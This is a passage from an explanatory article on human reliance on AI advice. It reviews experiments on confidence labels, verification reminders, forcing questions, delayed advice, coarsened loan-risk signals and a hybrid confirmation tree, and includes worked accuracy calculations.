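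However, a meta-analysis summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* reports a strong "human superiority effect". It separates people who only evaluate advice from people who must decide whether to follow it. The meta-analysis covers much more than investment, so people may treat AI advice differently in other areas.

People's beliefs about AI forecasts can also be less favourable than their behaviour in the investment experiments suggests. Verdickt and Stradi showed 3,600 people in the United States stock market predictions from human analysts, an AI or both. According to Scoop's *Do Investors Trust AI For Stock Market Predictions?*, participants believed the human analysts most and the AI least, and calling the AI "ChatGPT" did not help. People who understood AI better were more inclined to believe it, but this is only a correlation, since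 the researchers did not randomly teach some participants about AI. Men were more sceptical than women, which Verdickt thinks may reflect men's overconfidence in their own financial abilities.

People tend to underuse advice from other humans, so those who give AI advice the same weight are likely to underuse it too. This would fit the fact-checking results, because people who overrate their own evidence will discount good advice from any source.

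A preference for human advisers can still reduce reliance when people choose whether to consult an AI. Most experiments skip that choice by showing everyone the recommendation. Suppose only 30% of people open an AI tool in everyday use, and they follow it 70% of the time when it disagrees with them. In an experiment that shows everyone the recommendation, the follow rate might be 70%, but in everyday use the tool would change only 21% of the answers it could have changed.

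## Which design changes make reliance follow accuracy

When people are persuaded to use an AI tool more, they change more of their answers, but not always for the better. Researchers have therefore tried changing the advice itself, by adding confidence scores and warnings, delaying the advice, making people think before accepting it, and removing detail. Such changes can raise or lower the follow rate for all recommendations alike, or widen the discrimination gap, which is the difference between how often people follow right and wrong recommendations.

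The difference matters for someone like Clara, who followed the 80%-accurate system in 70% of their disagreements, whether or not it was right, and scored 74%. If a warning makes her follow it in only 50% of disagreements, again whether or not it is right, her score falls to 70%. Researchers who count only the wrong recommendations she accepts would still report a success, because her overreliance has fallen from 70% to 50%. If the warning reduced her reliance to 50% only when the system was wrong, she would score 76%.

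A wider gap also makes reliance follow accuracy more closely. For someone who judges each recommendation on its merits, the slope equals the gap, so Ben's gap of 30 points gave a slope of 0.3. Disclosing accuracy and giving outcome feedback work differently, by changing what people think of the system as a whole. A warning that lowers reliance on good and poor systems equally doesn't change the slope. A change that raises reliance equally doesn't either, but it can still be worthwhile if the system is much better than the people using it.

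### Confidence scores

A system is calibrated if its confidence scores match its results, so that about 80% of the recommendations it marks "80%" are right. Calibration alone does not widen the gap, because scores help people pick out mistakes only if right recommendations have higher scores, on average, than wrong ones. A system that marks every recommendation "80%" and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but it gives right and wrong recommendations the same score.

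Suppose a system labels half of its recommendations "high confidence". When people disagree with the system, they follow 80% of the labelled recommendations and 40% of the rest, without judging the content. If 90% of the labelled recommendations and 60% of the rest are right, people follow 64% of the right recommendations and 48% of the wrong ones, a gap of 16 points. If the labels are swapped, they follow 56% of the right recommendations and 72% of the wrong ones, a gap of −16 points.

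In a 2026 conference paper, *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested how 184 people responded to AI advice when its stated confidence matched its correctness and when it didn't. Each person answered 20 logic puzzles with five options, saw advice from a simulated AI and could then change their answer. The AI was right on ten puzzles and described itself as highly, moderately or slightly confident. Its confidence was high when right and low when wrong on eight puzzles, the reverse on seven, and moderate on the other five.

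Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after the advice when the AI's confidence matched its correctness (95% range 18 to 23), but by only 2 points when it did not (0 to 4). High confidence made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. The researchers report odds ratios, not follow rates, so the size of the gap is unclear. Still, people seem to have responded to the confidence label much as in the example above, and the benefit seems to have depended on how well the AI's confidence indicated when it was wrong.

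Participants rated the advice about equally useful whether its confidence matched its correctness (2.21 out of 4) or not (2.09). They rated high-confidence advice more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 versus 1.87). A company that tested its labels by asking users what they found helpful could therefore end up with an overconfident system.

The 20-point gain is probably more than a real confidence score would produce. The matching labels, which the researchers call "calibrated", separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, whereas even a well-calibrated system sometimes gives a wrong answer with high confidence. The two kinds of label also appeared on different puzzles, in the same order for everyone, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles. Because everyone saw labels, the experiment cannot show whether advice with labels is better than advice without them.

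Other experiments give reason to expect less from showing people the AI's confidence. Rechkemmer and Yin found that a model's overall accuracy generally influenced people more than its confidence in each prediction. In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, fact-checkers often overrode well-calibrated probabilities, even those close to certainty. Fregosi and colleagues discuss an experiment by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) in which exaggerating an AI's confidence sometimes made people more accurate. Exaggeration would help if people otherwise gave the AI too little weight, but it also makes the AI's confident mistakes more persuasive and misleads the user.

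### Warnings, highlighted words and hidden answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three ways of making people more careful with a language model. They recruited 400 US adults, about 100 per condition, and gave each two difficult questions from the law-school admission test (LSAT) and two photographs of jars with contents to count by eye. Participants answered, read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose advice that was right on half of the LSAT questions.

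One group saw the plain advice, which recommended an answer and explained it. A second group saw the same advice with a one-sentence reminder to verify it. For a third group, the researchers highlighted words that the model had given a low probability. The last group saw an argument that led to the answer without stating it, or a calculation without its final step.

The table shows how often people followed advice that differed from their first answer. For the jars, advice counts as right if it was closer to the truth than the person's own guess, and as followed if the person moved more than halfway towards it.

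| Task | Format | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT | plain | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| LSAT | reminder | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| LSAT | highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| LSAT | hidden answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |
| Jars | plain | 80% | 61% | 19 points |
| Jars | reminder | 74% | 53% | 21 points |
| Jars | highlighted words | 80% | 58% | 22 points |
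| Jars | hidden answer | 45% | 45% | 0 points |

On the LSAT questions, highlighting reduced how often people followed correct and incorrect recommendations by similar amounts, so the gap between the two rates barely changed. Measuring only overreliance would have made highlighting look effective. The gap may have barely changed because the highlights marked the model's uncertainty about its wording. That uncertainty can be high when the model could write either "so" or "therefore" but strongly favours one conclusion, and it can be low when the conclusion is wrong.

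The reminder did best on the LSAT questions. Bo and colleagues found that it significantly improved the ratio between the two follow rates (p = .04), but this is weak evidence. Each condition had only about 175 disagreements to analyse, so the 17-point increase in the gap has a margin of error of roughly 21 points either way. The researchers also tested three formats on several outcomes, which made it more likely that one would succeed by chance. On the jars, the reminder widened the gap by only 2 points. Bo and colleagues add that people may stop noticing a fixed warning after seeing it many times.

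Hiding the answer made people do more work, and on the jars it nearly doubled the ratio of time spent on the advice to time spent on the first guess. It also removed the gap there, but if any movement towards the advice counts as following it, the gap instead rose from 6 points to 10. Under either definition, people used good advice much less, perhaps because they did not want to finish the calculation.

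None of the three formats significantly changed final accuracy on either task. Across all groups, participants answered 36% of the LSAT questions correctly before the advice and 46% after it, but they would have scored about 50% by copying the advice every time. Making people more sceptical of all advice would therefore have been the wrong aim here, even though they accepted around half of the wrong recommendations.

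### Questions to answer before accepting

A stronger way to slow people down is to make them answer a question about the AI's work before they can continue. Designers call this a cognitive forcing function, and the idea comes from checklists in medicine and aviation. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested it on 214 people who reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. The researchers had planted an error in three of the five plans, and these errors carried over into the drafts.

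After a first look, 45 people had to identify an assumption behind one step of the plan, 50 had to consider what would happen if a key step changed or failed, 59 had to do both, and 60 only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the plan and the draft. The researchers counted people as overreliant if, in their feedback, they accepted work that contained a planted error, and as underreliant if they rejected work that had none.

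People who looked for assumptions were overreliant significantly less often than people who answered the "what if" question (p = .008), but no group differed significantly from the people who clicked "Proceed" without being asked a question. The groups did not differ reliably in underreliance. Participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful.

Two of the paper's analyses also contradict each other. In the simple comparison, people who looked for assumptions gave the most accurate feedback. In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, their odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half those of the "Proceed" group (odds ratio 0.45, p = .002). The second analysis also showed higher accuracy on tasks that contained errors, although raw accuracy was lower on those tasks. Both reversals would make sense if the second analysis had accidentally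 predicted inaccurate feedback. The assumptions question would then have a real benefit over no question, but only a check of the data could confirm this.

Earlier evidence for forcing functions is more favourable. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), as described by Ghosh and colleagues, these designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, though participants tended to dislike the designs that worked best. However, reduced overreliance does not show that the gap widened, as the results for highlighted words showed.

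### Advice on request or after a disagreement

Another approach is to change when people see the advice. In a follow-up to their experiment with accuracy labels, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, 2026) again asked people whether two photographs showed the same person. The advice came from a face-recognition model that was right 92.5% of the time.

In one experiment, 80 people each judged 160 pairs. For half of the pairs they saw the AI's verdict immediately, and for the other half they saw it only if they asked, which they did about a quarter of the time. Overall accuracy was similar in the two conditions (p = .26). When people had to ask, they made slightly more mistakes on pairs that the AI had judged correctly (p = .049) and did relatively better on pairs that it had judged wrongly. A general reduction in reliance would produce this pattern.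 People who asked for the verdict tended to follow it, probably because they asked when they were unsure.

In another experiment, 86 people judged 40 pairs without help, 40 with the AI's verdict shown immediately, and 40 under a selective format. In the selective format, they answered first and saw the AI's verdict only if it disagreed. They then switched to 59% of the right verdicts and 16% of the wrong ones, a gap of 43 points. Their accuracy rose from about 88% to 93.2%, slightly above the AI's accuracy.

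Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed advice can reduce overreliance while increasing underreliance, partly because people agreed with the AI less often when they saw its verdict only after disagreeing with it. But this selective format left out the many cases where people would have agreed with the AI anyway, which the immediate format included. That difference alone would be expected to lower agreement.

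A fairer comparison uses the first answers in the selective format to estimate what people would have said without help. Those answers matched 89.4% of the AI's right verdicts and 25.6% of its wrong ones. When the verdict appeared immediately, people matched 94.0% and 28.3%. Immediate advice therefore removed 43% of the expected disagreement with right verdicts and 4% of that with wrong ones. The corresponding figures for the selective format were 59% and 16%. On this calculation, the selective format increased reliance on both right and wrong advice, while the gap between the two stayed about the same, at 43 points compared with 40.

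The rates for wrong advice are imprecise because each person saw only three wrong verdicts per format. Still, people did significantly worse with the selective format than with immediate advice when the AI was wrong, and significantly better when it was right. One reason is that the selective format gave no warning when a person and the AI made the same mistake. Another may be that a message announcing a disagreement is more persuasive than a verdict already on the screen. The two formats did not differ reliably in overall accuracy.

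### What explanations add

To measure what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare it with the same recommendation alone. In a third face-matching experiment, with 77 people, Kokje and colleagues always showed the AI's verdict and added a score for how similar the two faces were, either immediately or on request. Participants were no more accurate than people in the earlier experiment who saw only the verdict. Those who asked for the score followed the AI less often, probably because they already doubted the verdict, and they did worse when the verdict was right.

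Similarity scores are among the few additions that several teams have tested on the same task. Kokje and colleagues review three earlier face-matching studies, none of which found that the scores reduced overreliance. Richer explanations, which give reasons for the AI's decision, have not reliably done better. Kokje and colleagues describe an experiment on artificial faces by Boyd and colleagues (2022), in which the AI's decision improved people's performance but maps of the image regions behind it did not. Kokje's team also cites studies of other tasks, and explanations helped in some, made no difference in others and increased overreliance in others. Explanations also brought no further benefit in the LSAT experiment by Bansal's team.

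An explanation can widen the gap between reliance on correct and incorrect recommendations only if it is less convincing when the recommendation is wrong. Language models can write a plausible argument for almost any answer. This may be why the gap was only 10 points on the LSAT questions for Bo's participants, who all read an explanation with the plain advice. Explanations are more likely to help when people can check them, for example against a document or their own knowledge, which would fit the better results Berger and colleagues found with feedback.

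### Coarser risk signals

In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) improved decisions by giving people less information. In late 2024 they recruited 149 US loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. Each specialist decided whether to approve 50 real loan applications, ten under each of five conditions, and earned 10 cents for each correct decision. For each application, an AI trained on the records of about 300,000 applicants estimated the chance that the borrower would repay on time.

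The specialists saw either no AI estimate, the estimate as a percentage, or only whether it was above or below a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%. The best decision changed at 50%, because wrongly approving a loan cost them as much as wrongly refusing one.

| What specialists saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 68% |
| Full percentage | 70% |
| Above or below 30% | 69% |
| Above or below 50% | 74% |
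| Above or below 70% | 67% |
| AI alone | 82% |

The formula from the fact-checking experiment shows how giving people less information can help. Suppose a specialist gives the AI half the weight it deserves (b = 0.5) and their own evidence the right weight (c = 1). From the application alone, they put the chance of repayment at 40%. If they see that the AI's estimate is 55%, they end up at about 42% and refuse the loan, although the AI's estimate was the better guide. If they learn only that the estimate is above 50%, and 80% of applicants with such estimates repay, they end up at about 57% and approve the loan.

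Pooling the weak "yes" with stronger ones makes the weak one more convincing and the stronger ones less convincing. If the specialist's own reading is 25% and the AI's estimate is 95%, they will approve the loan when they see the full percentage (59%) but refuse it when they see only "above 50%" (40%). Whether showing only a range helps depends on which kind of case is more common. The threshold matters too, because "above 30%" includes many applicants whom the specialist should refuse. Consistent with this, the thresholds of 30% and 70% did no better than having no AI at all.

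In this experiment, the specialists' own reading of an application contained no useful information beyond the AI's estimate, so their best strategy was to follow the AI every time. If they followed right and wrong recommendations equally often, their accuracy implies that they followed about 14% of recommendations with the full percentage and 42% with the 50% threshold. The benefit seems to come from relying more on a system that was worth following, not from better judging when it was wrong. A yes-or-no signal from a poor system might increase reliance just as much.

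The improvement over the full percentage was 4 points, or 2.9 when the researchers compared decisions on the same applications. The smaller figure has a range of roughly 0.2 to 5.6, so the effect is probably real but could be slight. The researchers had predicted the effect, and it appeared in all five blocks of decisions. The specialists also decided about three seconds faster than with the full percentage. Yet when they could choose, 69 wanted the full percentage, 45 a yes-or-no signal and 35 no AI, and many of them preferred a threshold above 50%.

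### Dividing up the advice

Designers can also divide advice into parts. For example, an AI that reads a scan and a patient's notes could give a separate verdict on each. This might reduce the double counting that Agarwal and colleagues found among radiologists, because someone who has already studied the scan could give little weight to the AI's reading of it and more to its reading of the notes. But this helps only radiologists who understand that the AI's reading of the scan overlaps with their own. Those who treat every verdict as independent evidence would still count the scan twice.

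Showing two candidate answers instead of one leaves more of the judging to people. Suppose an AI's first choice is right 60% of the time and one of its top two is right 80% of the time. To do as well as people who always accept the first choice, people who see both answers unranked must pick the right one in three quarters of the cases where it is present (0.6 ÷ 0.8). Showing two candidates therefore helps people who can recognise a good answer but lowers the accuracy of those who would have to guess.

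Splitting a task into parts gives people smaller things to check, but errors add up. If the AI gets each of three parts right 90% of the time and any error spoils the result, the whole is right 73% of the time. A person who catches half the errors without adding new ones raises this to 86%. Whether this is better than showing two candidate answers depends on whether people find it easier to check steps or to compare finished answers. The plans in Ghosh's experiment were already divided into steps, and many people still missed the planted errors.

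### Sample sizes and repeated tests

None of these experiments both had a large sample in every condition and was repeated on a different task. The table compares them. Experiments that show every format to every participant need fewer people, but seeing one format may affect how participants respond to the next.

| Change | People (per condition) | Decisions per person | Right advice | Wrong advice | Tested more than once? |
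|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High instead of low confidence (Fregosi) | 184 (all) | 20 | followed more | followed more | one task |
| Reminder to verify (Bo) | 400 (about 100) | 4 | 66% to 71% on LSAT | 56% to 44% on LSAT | little change in gap on second task |
| Assumptions question (Ghosh) | 214 (45 to 60) | 5 | no reliable change | no reliable change | five writing tasks, one sample |
| Advice on request (Kokje) | 80 (all) | 160 | probably followed less | probably followed less | one task |
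| Advice after a disagreement (Kokje) | 86 (all) | 120 | 43% to 59% | 4% to 16% | one task |
| Yes-or-no signal (Dreyfuss) | 149 (all) | 50 | probably followed more | probably followed more | one task, five blocks |

The reminder is the only change in the table that shows signs of widening the gap, and the increase is within the margin of error. The best-supported gain in accuracy came from the yes-or-no signal, but it involved a system that people should always have followed. The most consistent finding across studies is that similarity scores do not help people spot a face-recognition system's mistakes.

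### Letting a rule decide

If people cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones, a designer can stop asking them to. The hybrid confirmation tree combines human and AI judgements by a fixed rule:

1. One person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer, and the AI judges it separately.
2. If the two agree, their shared answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without help, and that answer is final.

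Nobody decides whether to trust the AI, because nobody sees its recommendation. On a question with two options, the result is the same as a majority vote of two people and the AI, but the second person has to work only on disputed cases. Let each person's accuracy be h and the AI's a. If all three make errors independently, the tree's accuracy is

ah + h[a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

where the part in square brackets is the share of cases that need a second person. When the AI is right in a disagreement, the second person sides with it with probability h, and when it is wrong, with probability 1 − h. The rule therefore has a built-in discrimination gap of 2h − 1, which is 40 points for people who are right 70% of the time.

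| Each person alone | AI alone | Tree | Cases needing a second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 74% | 44% |
| 70% | 70% | 78% | 42% |
| 70% | 80% | 83% | 38% |
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 32% |

With ordinary advice, a 70%-accurate person using a 70%-accurate AI would need a 40-point gap between how often they follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice to match the tree's 78%. If they cannot tell right advice from wrong, they will score 70% however often they follow it. *Beyond AI advice*, the reanalysis of earlier datasets, found the tree more accurate than ordinary advice. Its evidence covers more than one task, unlike the evidence for most of the other design changes. But a reanalysis combines judgements that people have already made, so it cannot show whether they would take less care if they knew that someone else might settle the case.

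The selective format in the face-matching experiment resembles the tree, except that the first person settled disagreements after seeing the AI's answer. A second judge would have no earlier answer to defend and would not be deferring to the AI. If second judges had been as accurate on the disputed pairs as people's initial answers were across all pairs, the tree would have been about 96% accurate, compared with 93.2% for selective advice. The true figure would be lower, because pairs that one person gets wrong tend to be hard for others too.

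That dependence between errors is the tree's main weakness. If the people and the AI are each right 70% of the time, the tree's advantage disappears when second judges are right on only half of the disputed cases. When the first person and the AI make the same mistake, the tree accepts it without further checks.

The tree also takes more work. The first person has to judge every case in full, so the AI saves them no time, and between a third and nearly half of the cases in the table need a second person. In a clinic, that could mean waiting for another specialist, and the first doctor, who may know the patient, no longer has the final say.

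The tree is also unsuitable when the AI is much more accurate than the people. The two people can outvote the AI, so the tree beats the AI alone only if the AI is less accurate than the answers the two people agree on. When two people with accuracy h agree on a two-option question, they are right with probability h² / (h² + (1 − h)²), assuming independent errors. This is about 69% for people who are right 60% of the time, 84% for people who are right 70% of the time, and 94% for people who are right 80% of the time.
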